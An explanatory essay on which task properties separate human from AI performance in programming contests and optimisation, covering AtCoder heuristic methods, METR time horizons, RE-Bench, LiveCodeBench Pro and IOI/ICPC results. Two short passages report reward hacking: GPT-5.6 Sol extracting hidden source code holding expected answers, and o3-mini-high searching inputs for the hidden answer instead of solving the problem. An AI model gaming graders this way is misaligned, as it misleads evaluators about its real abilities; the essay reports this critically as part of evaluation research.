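# Which task properties separate human from machine performance in programming competitions and optimisation

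## Two kinds of programming contest and the task properties in question

In a programming contest, people write programs to solve set problems within a fixed time, and software judges each program by running it on test inputs. Since only the program counts, an AI system can compete on nearly the same terms as a person. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs such contests, had an OpenAI agent compete against the human finalists in both divisions of its 2026 World Tour Finals. An agent is an AI model run in a loop, in which it writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. AtCoder promised an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the agent and took first place, according to its announcements of the two finals, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* and *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. Such matches help show which features of a task favour people and which favour machines.

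The two divisions correspond to the two main kinds of contest. In an exact-solution contest, every problem has correct answers, and a program passes its tests or fails them. In a score-based contest, contestants work on an optimisation problem whose best answer nobody can compute, and their rank depends on how good their programs' answers are. AtCoder calls these "heuristic contests". A heuristic is a method that finds good answers without guaranteeing that they are the best.

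### Problems with exact answers

A practice problem called Frog 1 is a small example of the exact kind. A frog starts on the first of a row of stones and must reach the last, jumping one or two stones ahead each time. Each jump adds the difference in height between the two stones to a total, and the task is to find the smallest possible total. In the sample given in Olympiads' *Educational DP Contest AtCoder A*, the stones have heights 10, 30, 40 and 20, and the answer is 30.

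The standard solution works along the row and records the lowest total for reaching each stone. iastm writes it out in a few lines in *A* (the problem's letter in its set). The total is 20 for stone 2 and 30 for stone 3, whether the frog jumps to stone 3 directly or by way of stone 2. The frog can reach stone 4 from stone 3 for 30 + 20 = 50, or from stone 2 for 20 + 10 = 30, so the answer is 30. The method cannot miss a lower total, because the last jump to any stone must start from one of the two stones before it. It is also fast, needing only about a hundred steps for a row of a hundred stones, which has more than 10^20 possible routes.

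Contest problems are usually much harder than this, but they also have an intended method that someone can prove correct, and tests that check whether a program uses that method or an equally good one. The contests differ mostly in how they add up the results.

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. ICPC Ateneo's *Contest Rules*, for a regional round, set ten or more problems in five hours. Partial solutions earn nothing, according to UMich Programming Team's *A Typical ICPC Styled Contest*, and each wrong attempt at a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes to its tie-breaking time. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, gives partial credit. Under its 2026 rules, contestants have three tasks in five hours on each of two days, and each task is split into subtasks with their own points.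 But a subtask normally earns the score of its worst test, so one wrong answer can lose all of its points. AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final had five tasks worth between 900 and 2,500 points, with a five-minute penalty for a wrong attempt. Codeforces, a website with frequent online rounds, hosts the same kind of contest.

### Problems without a computable best answer

The best-known score-based contests are the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC) and the Marathon Matches of Topcoder, an American contest platform. Many of their problems resemble logistics problems. In *Marathon Match 102*, for instance, the contestant runs a delivery company whose trucks can carry any number of items across a city but cannot deliver to customers, so couriers must make the final deliveries.

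*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reprints in full a simpler delivery problem, ahc006. The map is a square grid, 800 units on a side, with an office in the middle. There are 1,000 orders, each with a restaurant and a destination. The program must pick exactly 50 of them and plan a tour that starts and ends at the office and visits each chosen restaurant before the matching destination. The courier can carry any number of meals at once and moves only along the grid directions. A tour of length L earns 10^8/(1000 + L) points, rounded, so cutting a tour from 5,000 units to 4,000 raises the score from 16,667 to 20,000. The total over 100 test inputs decides the ranking. AtCoder (2021) gave contestants four hours to write the program and allowed the program two seconds for each input.

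No method like the frog's is available here. There are about 10^85 ways to choose the 50 orders, and each choice leaves a hundred stops to put in sequence. Sequencing them is a version of the travelling salesman problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method always finds the best answer in reasonable time as the input grows. A contestant can instead write a program that finds a decent tour and spends the rest of its two seconds improving it.

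The first tour can be crude. QMUL's lecture notes *Heuristic Algorithms* describe the nearest-neighbour method, which always goes next to the closest unvisited place. For ahc006, the program would pick 50 convenient orders and apply the same rule, skipping any destination whose meal it has not yet collected.

The next step is to improve the tour. *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.1 講義スライド(山登り法・焼きなまし法編)* (takumi152, 2025), slides for a beginners' lecture, teaches this with the same problem. The lecture keeps the chosen orders fixed and changes only the sequence of stops. In the simplest version, hill climbing, the program makes a small change, such as moving one restaurant earlier in the tour, and undoes it if the tour becomes longer. It repeats this until time runs out. Hill climbing soon gets stuck at a tour that every small change makes longer, even though a quite different tour would be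 much shorter.

Simulated annealing changes one step of this loop. When a change makes the tour longer by d, the program sometimes keeps it anyway, with probability exp(−d/T). T is the "temperature", which the program lowers as it runs. For d = 5, the probability is 0.61 at T = 10 and 0.007 at T = 1. At high temperatures, the search therefore accepts many bad changes and can leave a poor region. As T falls, it becomes almost the same as hill climbing and mostly improves the current tour.

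In takumi152's example, the temperature falls from 1,000 to 10. After a fraction t of the running time it is 1000^(1−t) × 10^t, so it is 100 at the halfway point, one second in. The program accepts a change that adds 100 units to the tour with probability 0.90 at the start, 0.37 after one second, and about 1 in 22,000 at the end.

Beam search, the other main method in these contests, builds an answer in stages instead of altering a complete one. At each stage the program extends every partial answer it holds in every possible way and keeps only the best few. *AtCoder Heuristic First-step Vol.2*, by 青木, gives a small example in which four opening moves, A, B, C and D, score 3, 5, 2 and 4. A greedy program keeps only B, and the best total it can then reach is 10. A beam search that keeps two candidates also keeps D, which leads to 11. On ahc006, a beam search would extend partial tours one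 stop at a time.

Whether annealing or beam search works better depends on the problem. Annealing can revise any part of an answer at any time, and on an exercise in scheduling a year of contests, 青木's annealing program scored 128.2 million points, against 126.1 million for 青木's beam search. Beam search works better when changing one part of an answer ruins everything after it, as in a sequence of swaps where each depends on the ones before.

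### Provisional scores, performance and rating

AHC contests are either short, lasting about four hours, or long, lasting one to two weeks. Contestants can submit any number of times, with a wait between submissions, and see a score on a hidden set of 50 to 300 inputs. In short contests that score usually determines the ranking, as it did for ahc006. In long contests it is provisional. AtCoder afterwards runs each contestant's last submission on a larger set of fresh inputs, and a program that happened to suit the provisional inputs can drop in the ranking. The AtCoder rules for the 2026 heuristic final have the same arrangement, with one problem over two days, five minutes between submissions, and no submissions accepted overnight.

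Raw scores mean little outside their own contest, since points for a delivery tour are not comparable with points for a schedule. AtCoder therefore converts each contestant's rank into a number called performance, which also depends on who else took part. Performance usually lies between 0 and 3,500 and can be compared across problems.

A rating summarises a contestant's performances over many contests. AtCoder designed the rating for its heuristic division in 2021 so that a bad contest could never lower it, in order to reward a contestant's best results over the average ones. *AHC rating calculation* (siman-man, 2023) provides code that shows how this worked. The formula turns each performance into a hundred entries, the first equal to the performance itself and the rest progressively lower. It then pools the entries from all contests and takes a weighted average of the top hundred, with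 the highest entries weighted most heavily. Someone whose only result is a performance of 2,400 has a rating of about 1,400. A second 2,400 raises it to roughly 1,770. If the second result is 800 instead, the rating still rises by about ten points.

AtCoder's *AHC's New Rating System* kept the principle in 2025 but introduced two changes. Old performances now count for less as they age, and a short contest that year counted half as much as a long one. The lopsidedness does little harm when rating people, since they skip contests and AtCoder wants them to take risks. But Imajuku and colleagues point out that one exceptional result can inflate the rating of an AI system that attempts every problem, and they recommend using the plain average of its performances instead.

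### Properties that often go together

Imajuku and colleagues describe the two kinds of contest as "short-duration, exact-solution" and "long-duration, score-based". These labels fit the extremes, but a contest's length and the way it judges solutions can vary independently.

Length is the obvious property. A four-hour AHC is shorter than an ICPC round, although an ICPC team has many problems to solve and an AHC contestant has one. The time allowed also differs from the time a person needs. 梶原 (2026), in *AHCの楽しみ方*, a talk for newcomers, advises full commitment for the four hours of a short contest, whereas people fit a ten-day contest around work or school. A ten-day contest may therefore involve far fewer hours of work than its length suggests. In a short contest, a person can need more time than is allowed. arr28, in *First 4-hour AHC*, names coding time as the main constraint. arr28 was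 448th when the contest closed, then kept working and reached a score good enough for 247th in the extended standings. Coding time may hardly constrain a machine.

Openness has two parts: nobody knows the best answer, and many approaches are worth trying. All score-based contests have the first, but they vary widely in the second. A problem on which every contestant uses simulated annealing, for example, has little of it. When AtCoder's *AHC Survey* (2024) called for new problem writers, it asked for problems on which even the top contestants would choose different approaches, especially for long contests, rather than ones where everybody follows the same strategy and small differences decide the ranking.

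By heuristic character I would be tempted to mean the same thing as openness, but the two differ.

Heuristic character means that progress comes from experiment rather than proof. If ahc006 were reduced to choosing three orders out of five, there would be only 900 possible sequences of stops. A computer could check them all to find the best answer, although annealing would still work. At full size, contestants must experiment, because no theory supplies the right starting temperature or mix of changes. In *日本橋ハーフマラソン 2026冬 (AtCoder Heuristic Contest 060)*, tomerun (2026) develops a solution to another AHC problem this way. An early version moves at random and scores 36,687 points. Adding a second type of action, used 1 to 2 per cent of the time where it is possible, raises the score to 86,494. tomerun found that percentage by trying various values.

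How much contestants can learn from experiments depends on how fast and reliable the feedback is. Exact-solution contests give a nearly final verdict with little detail. IOI contestants see their score for each subtask and the number of one failing test, but not the test itself, and ICPC teams receive penalty time for wrong guesses. In an AHC, the official score may be provisional, but contestants also have a tool that generates as many practice inputs as they want. Running a hundred inputs for ahc006 takes 200 seconds on a single processor core, so a contestant can find out within four minutes whether an idea helped, although a slightly better total on a hundred random inputs may be due to chance.

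The last property is whether the goal is stated in full, as it is in both kinds of contest. The ahc006 statement gives the scoring formula, the rules for a legal tour and the method for generating the random inputs. Nobody knows the best tour, but anyone can use the formula to compare two tours objectively. Much engineering work lacks a fully stated goal. For example, a client who wants "better" delivery routes may not have decided how to weigh fuel against late meals.

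A single contest combines all of these properties. An ahc006 contestant has four hours and no known best answer, works by trial and error, gets test results within minutes, and has a goal written as a formula. If a machine beat every person at it, or lost to most of them, the result alone would not show which of these properties predicts who does better.

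## Why long tasks were expected to favour people: RE-Bench

Until 2025, the common expectation was that people would keep outperforming machines on long tasks. The main argument assumes that a task has k necessary steps and that an agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The agent then completes the whole task with probability q^k. With q = 0.99, it completes ten steps 90 per cent of the time, a hundred steps 37 per cent of the time, and five hundred steps less than 1 per cent of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, calls this the textbook picture of how their performance declines.

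People make mistakes too, so the calculation favours them only if they make fewer or catch more of them. Two related arguments favour people for other reasons. The first is that people accumulate insight. Someone who spends a week on a delivery problem learns which orders cause trouble and understands the problem better on the fifth day than on the first. An agent's model normally stays the same throughout and can only consult its notes.

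The second argument is that little training data shows how people carry out long tasks. The internet has many finished programs and short answers, but few records of the false starts and changes of plan in a month of work. Developers can partly make up for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that this method is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm.

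There is good evidence that familiarity with a problem helps people a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared how quickly different people fixed issues in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. In a contest this advantage shrinks, because everyone first sees the problem when the clock starts.

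### Errors that an agent can repair

The formula q^k treats every error as final, but an agent that runs its code can notice a crash and fix the error. If the agent makes an error in one step in a hundred and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar model, in which an agent either recovers from an error or fails. Whether it completes a long run then depends mainly on how often it recovers.

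How often agents recover is less clear. The same paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs, in which an agent that had gone wrong once often stayed off course and seldom noticed what it had done wrong. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, argues that success falls with task length even faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 33 per cent, but the model completed only 22 per cent. The paper's explanation is that agents tend to stick to a wrong hypothesis once they have formed it.

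I would not generalise from that model, though. Average success across all ten models fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones, whereas the same calculation gives about 34 per cent for long tasks. On the very longest tasks, average success was 52.1 per cent, and three of the stronger models stayed at 79 per cent or above.

Kwa and colleagues' analysis of failed runs also suggests that newer models can overcome the tendency to repeat errors. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating actions that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

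Length can also make the individual steps harder, so that q falls as k grows. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and comparing their accuracy on the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the shared ones. The longer version also had longer lookup lists, which seem to have caused the largest part of the drop. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from having more to read.

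A failed attempt matters even less in a score-based contest, because the contestant keeps the best program so far and loses only time. If an agent completes a hundred-step improvement in 37 per cent of attempts, it has a 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A longer contest then helps the agent by allowing more attempts.

This reply to the error argument holds only if the agent has a quick, reliable score to tell good attempts from bad ones, and if its attempts have a real chance of turning out differently. The practice inputs of an AHC problem mostly provide such a score.

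The second condition often fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task. If each run were a coin toss, only about 3 per cent of tasks would give the same result all six times. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks, and more attempts would have helped mainly with the mixed third.

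### The crossover in RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same open-ended tasks and compared their scores when each had 2, 8 or 32 hours to work. The seven tasks were in machine-learning engineering, and each was rated at eight hours of work. As in score-based contests, a program computed a score for each solution. Another eight-hour task in METR's collection, for example, is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors, without losing any of its functions.

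On RE-Bench, agents led at first, but people overtook them with more time. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which people and agents replicate AI research papers, found the same pattern and cites RE-Bench as the precedent. In an extended 36-hour run, o1 was ahead of the human participants early on and behind them after 24 hours. Human scores rose slowly in the first hours, perhaps because the participants were still digesting the paper.

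This is what the insight argument predicts, but the comparison also favoured people for a reason that has little to do with insight. The PaperBench participants worked part-time over four weeks, and only their active hours and the time spent on any experiments they left running were counted. They could sleep on a problem and return with a new idea without using any counted time, while the agent had no such breaks. o1 also tended to stop early, which would flatten its curve even if there were no general limit on what machines can do with more time.

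Scores on long budgets also depend on how the evaluator fills the time. A person keeps building on one solution, whereas RE-Bench made up its long agent budgets from several short runs. The simplest way to combine such runs is to keep the best result, but each extra run then adds less on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the best of sixteen about 1.8. Each run also starts from scratch, without using the work done in the others. A curve of score against time budget built this way flattens even if the agent could have made good use of one long run.

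*AutoDataBench* (2026) shows how much a single agent can gain from more time. In this benchmark, agents write new tasks based on existing ones, normally within 45 minutes. When one agent, kimi-k3, had 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and its score on its weakest group of tasks rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The ranking of the groups by score also changed, so the agent's relative strengths depended on the time limit.

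None of this settles whether people would still overtake a current agent on RE-Bench. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro did better on the benchmark than the Gemini 2.5 models, especially on two of the tasks, but its total was still substantially below the company's alert threshold for dangerous research ability. Those comparisons were with older models and a threshold, so someone would have to compare a current agent with people at several time budgets again to find out whether the crossover has moved.

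### What METR's time horizon measures

METR has since relied on a different measure, the time horizon, which gives some indirect evidence. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, ranging from choosing the right file in a few seconds to software projects of up to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on each. They then fitted a curve, which one can write as

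success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the rate is one half, whatever the value of β. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By early 2025 the company's o3 had reached about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months in between.

These curves offer another check on the error argument. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, which is the formula q^k with each minute as a step. Its success rate would then halve with every h minutes added, and it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models reached 80 per cent only on tasks a sixth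 to a quarter as long as the horizon.

The difference is larger for long tasks. With a factor of five, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 12 per cent on tasks ten times the horizon, while Ord's rule gives 0.1 per cent. Ord had called the evidence for a constant failure rate only suggestive, and in 2026 he concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on.

Zhao objects that the curves cannot show this either. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. Average success is 45 per cent on one-hour tasks and 36 per cent on two-hour tasks, where a single constant failure rate would have predicted 20 per cent. The agent's failure rate is constant during each task, but the mix of easy and hard tasks makes it look as if the agent becomes more reliable as it works. The same curve could arise if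 errors became more frequent during each task. We therefore cannot tell from the decline of success with length whether errors are accumulating.

A time horizon is also easy to confuse with a time budget, which is how long an agent is allowed to work. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, and an agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than that. An evaluator could give an agent with a two-hour horizon a budget of ten minutes or ten days.

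METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By that standard, an ICPC round is a collection of short tasks.

METR calculates the time horizon from passes and failures, so it has to convert scores into one or the other. On RE-Bench, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Winning a contest is much harder, because the winner has to beat the best person.

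### The estimates in 2026

Horizons grew quickly during 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, used an enlarged set of 228 tasks and put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks and published new results in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that, on the new scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

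These figures suggest that current agents would match an average expert's eight-hour score on many tasks like those in RE-Bench. But only seven of the original 170 tasks came from RE-Bench, so they are weak evidence about RE-Bench itself.

The exact numbers are uncertain. METR's January collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November collection includes longer tasks, but its human times are also mostly estimates.

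Choices in the analysis also matter more as models approach the limit of a task collection. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the speed of growth is better established than any model's horizon.

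However, doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating complicates the idea that an agent can try repeatedly and keep whatever scores best. If an agent can exploit the scoring program, more attempts give it more chances to do so. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its code. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended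 heavily on how METR counted such runs. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had originally counted as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR also warns against applying its time horizons to ordinary jobs, because its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require little background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones even after accounting for length. They also saw agents struggle where feedback was unclear. But performance had improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

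The lag was still there in November 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was nevertheless "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because it sets an extrapolation against company data on different tasks. Still, a gap that large would be hard to explain by task length alone, since both sources measure length by the time a person needs. Contest problems, with their fully stated goals, are much more like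 METR's tasks than like office work.

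## Contests with exact answers: from LiveCodeBench Pro to the 2026 finals

Exact-solution contests suggest that length is not the main thing that favours people over machines. A whole round lasts only a few hours, and good contestants solve many of the problems in minutes. Yet in June 2025 the best models tested on a new benchmark solved none of its hardest problems. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, argued that the cause was the kind of thinking these problems demand. The models did worst where a solution depends on noticing something unusual.

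### Knowledge, logic and observation

LiveCodeBench Pro has 584 problems, mostly from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. The researchers collected each problem during its contest, before anyone had posted a solution, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answer in training. Olympiad medallists and other strong competitors then labelled each problem by whether it mainly requires knowledge, logic or observation.

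The main difficulty in a knowledge-heavy problem is knowing the right technique and coding it correctly. In one example, contestants are given two strings of zeros and ones, up to a million digits long, and must find the fewest digits to change so that the shorter string appears inside the longer. Comparing the strings digit by digit at every position could take hundreds of billions of steps. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for combining long sequences, can count the mismatches at all positions at once.

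A logic-heavy problem requires a long derivation in which each step is fairly natural. In Group Projects, from Codeforces, the task is to count the ways of splitting as many as 200 numbers into groups so that the differences between each group's largest and smallest numbers add up to no more than a limit. A program can process the numbers in increasing order, recording how many groups are still open and the total so far. In the obvious version, the running total can fall far below zero, which leaves too many cases to track. Adding up the gaps between neighbouring numbers instead keeps the total between zero and the limit, which is at most 1,000, so about 40 million steps are enough.

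Colouring Game, also from Codeforces, is observation-heavy. Two players take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice paints two adjacent cells white, at least one of which must be red, and Bob does the same with blue. Whoever cannot move loses. The player whose colour has more cells always wins. If the counts are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches where the colours alternate, and the Grundy values of sufficiently long stretches repeat every 34 cells. A contestant who sees this can write the program in twenty lines.

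### What the 2025 scores show

Codeforces rates problems and contestants on one scale. A contestant rated r solves a problem rated d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)),

which is one half when the two ratings are equal and one in eleven when the problem is 400 points higher. Zheng and colleagues called problems up to 2000 easy, those up to 3000 medium and the rest hard. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best of 20 models, solved 83.1 per cent of the easy problems, 53.5 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5 per cent of human contestants. The other 19 models also scored zero on the hard problems.

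That zero is weak evidence of a difference between humans and models, because a human contestant of the same strength would also have solved almost nothing in the hard tier. According to the formula, a person rated 2116 would solve a problem rated 3000 about once in 160 attempts.

The differences between topics are better evidence of a machine-specific weakness, because people did about equally well on all of them while models varied widely. o4-mini-high was above grandmaster level in combinatorics, dynamic programming (the method that solves Frog 1) and segment trees (a way of storing data). But most models had ratings below 1500 in game theory and other topics that depend on observation. They also did badly on case work, where a program must handle many special situations separately.

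Part of this contrast may come from how Zheng and colleagues converted pass rates into ratings. On segment-tree problems, whose average difficulty is 2629, o4-mini-high solved 37 per cent and received a rating of 2495. On two-pointers problems, whose average difficulty is only 1777, it solved 75 per cent but received a rating of 1923. The conversion assumes that a model's success rate falls with difficulty as steeply as a person's. If it falls more gently, the model will receive a high rating on any topic whose problems are hard for people. The three topics in which o4-mini-high exceeded grandmaster level are also the three with the highest average difficulty, and ad hoc and greedy problems, where models did poorly, are among the easiest.

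That explanation does not fit interactive problems, in which the program has to discover hidden information by querying the judge's software. Their average difficulty is 2152, well above that of the ad hoc problems, and o4-mini-high's rating on them was still only about 1500. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, sometimes avoided the task. On one problem, its program looked for the hidden answer in the input, where a special testing mode would put it, and otherwise printed a default guess.

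The medallists also compared 125 rejected programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. It also had 45 more programs that failed on the sample inputs printed in the problem statement because, unlike the people, it could not run its programs before submitting them.

Running code helps contestants find ideas as well as catch mistakes. A contestant can check a fast program against a slow but certainly correct one on thousands of small inputs, and can tabulate small cases to look for a pattern. Zheng and colleagues expect a person to find the repeating values in Colouring Game by tabulating cases in this way. OpenAI had reported a Codeforces rating of 2719 for o4-mini with tools and several attempts per problem. Without tools, ten attempts raised the rating of o4-mini-medium from 1793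 to 2334, and Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to tools. Some of what looked like missing insight in their main test may therefore have been due to the models' inability to run code.

The model improved most with repeated attempts on five topics, including game theory, greedy problems and case work. The researchers say extra attempts help because a contestant can often guess the answer to an observation-heavy problem without proving it. Even with ten attempts, the model solved no hard problems.

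Longer reasoning helped less on problems that depend on observation. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons at length before answering, was rated almost 1,400 points higher in combinatorics than the company's V3, which does not. In game theory the gain was among the smallest of any topic, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning slightly lowered the rating. Zheng and colleagues left open whether this kind of reasoning has an inherent limit or would start to help once models passed some threshold.

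The ratings also depended on when a contest took place. Over recent rounds, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to about 1400. Contest organisers may have begun to choose problems that models tend to fail, to make cheating with AI less useful. If so, later scores would understate how much models improved.

### The same benchmark in 2026

Small models still showed the 2025 pattern in March 2026. On one set of the benchmark's problems, the 30-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) solved 88.1 per cent of the easy problems, 39.2 per cent of the medium ones and 0.7 per cent of the hard ones. With tools, it solved 2.2 per cent of the hard problems.

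Larger models did much better overall. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured 83.8 per cent for GLM 5.2 and 78.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with one attempt per problem and all difficulties pooled. A pooled score can hide failure on hard problems if the set contains few of them, so ratings are more useful here. The leaderboard in Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887 and GPT-5 at 2176. Codesota collects scores from different sources, so small differences mean little, but this gap of about 700 points is large. A contestant rated 2887 should solve about a third of problems rated 3000 and one in seven of those rated 3200.

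These figures are better evidence for the threshold than for the inherent limit. However, they come from models working alone on old problems, and don't measure how a system would perform in a live contest with a time limit and a judge.

### The IOI and ICPC up to 2025

OpenAI's first IOI result came in 2024, when its system finished in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). That is an average result, since about half of all contestants receive a medal. A year later, the company's system reached gold-medal level and ranked behind only five of the 330 human participants.

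For 2024, OpenAI trained a version of o1 specifically for coding and hand-designed a procedure for generating and choosing its submissions. It said it had not trained its 2025 system for the contest, so the improvement came with less preparation for the event. This gives little indication of how much computing power each run used.

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11.

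OpenAI's system competed under many of the same conditions as the students. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that it received the problems as the same PDF, had five hours, and submitted its programs to an official judge. Willison (2025) cites an OpenAI researcher as saying that the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. The main difference was that OpenAI could do more work at once, because it ran an ensemble of models while each student team had only one computer.

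Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second. The University of Tokyo, second among the human teams, also solved ten, but in 1,116 minutes.

The ten problems Gemini solved included problem C, which none of the top three teams solved, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025). St. Petersburg, the best human team, missed only C and therefore solved both of the problems that Gemini missed. The two were close in strength but failed on entirely different problems, so difficulty for people was already an imperfect guide to difficulty for machines.

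The 2026 World Finals were scheduled for Dubai, according to UChicago, whose team qualified. No AI company appears to have announced a result from the contest.

### How Nvidia's system outscored the IOI winner

In August 2026 a system built by Nvidia researchers scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI problems. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the highest score among nearly 400 human participants was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen. A gold medal required 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the best human on an IOI problem set.

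The underlying model, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra trained further on another model's worked solutions, was far from that level on its own. With one program per problem, a general-purpose version earned 304 points on the 2025 IOI, where a gold medal required 438.3. A method called GenCorrect raised its average to 502 by generating many programs, submitting a few and using the scores to improve the next ones.

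To see why this helps, suppose one program in a hundred solves a given subtask. Then 200 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one success. But the IOI allows only 50 submissions per problem, and ten programs picked at random would include a success less than 10 per cent of the time, so GenCorrect has to choose its submissions well or learn from them.

In the first round, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, each aimed at one subtask it chooses. The harness discards any that do not compile. It then picks ten dissimilar programs by starting with one and repeatedly adding the program whose text is least similar to any already picked. It groups each remaining program with whichever of the ten it most resembles. Because the harness submits only one program from each group, near-copies of the same idea use up fewer submissions. It chooses that program by crude signs,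 such as whether the code looks complete.

The judge returns a score for every subtask. After each round, the harness updates A(t), the best score any program has achieved so far on subtask t.

For the next round, the model receives this record and several earlier programs with their scores. It must choose a subtask that still has points to win, usually the one with the most, and can reuse ideas from the earlier programs or start again.

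Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and one program solves only the first while another solves only the second. The best result on each subtask counts, so nobody has to combine the two programs. The best scores so far are 20, 30 and 0, and all 200 programs in the next round are written for the third subtask. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the allowance of 50.

GenCorrect resembles beam search, but with complete programs in place of partial answers. Unlike beam search, it keeps some programs because they differ from the others or do well on a subtask where the rest fail, even if their total scores are lower.

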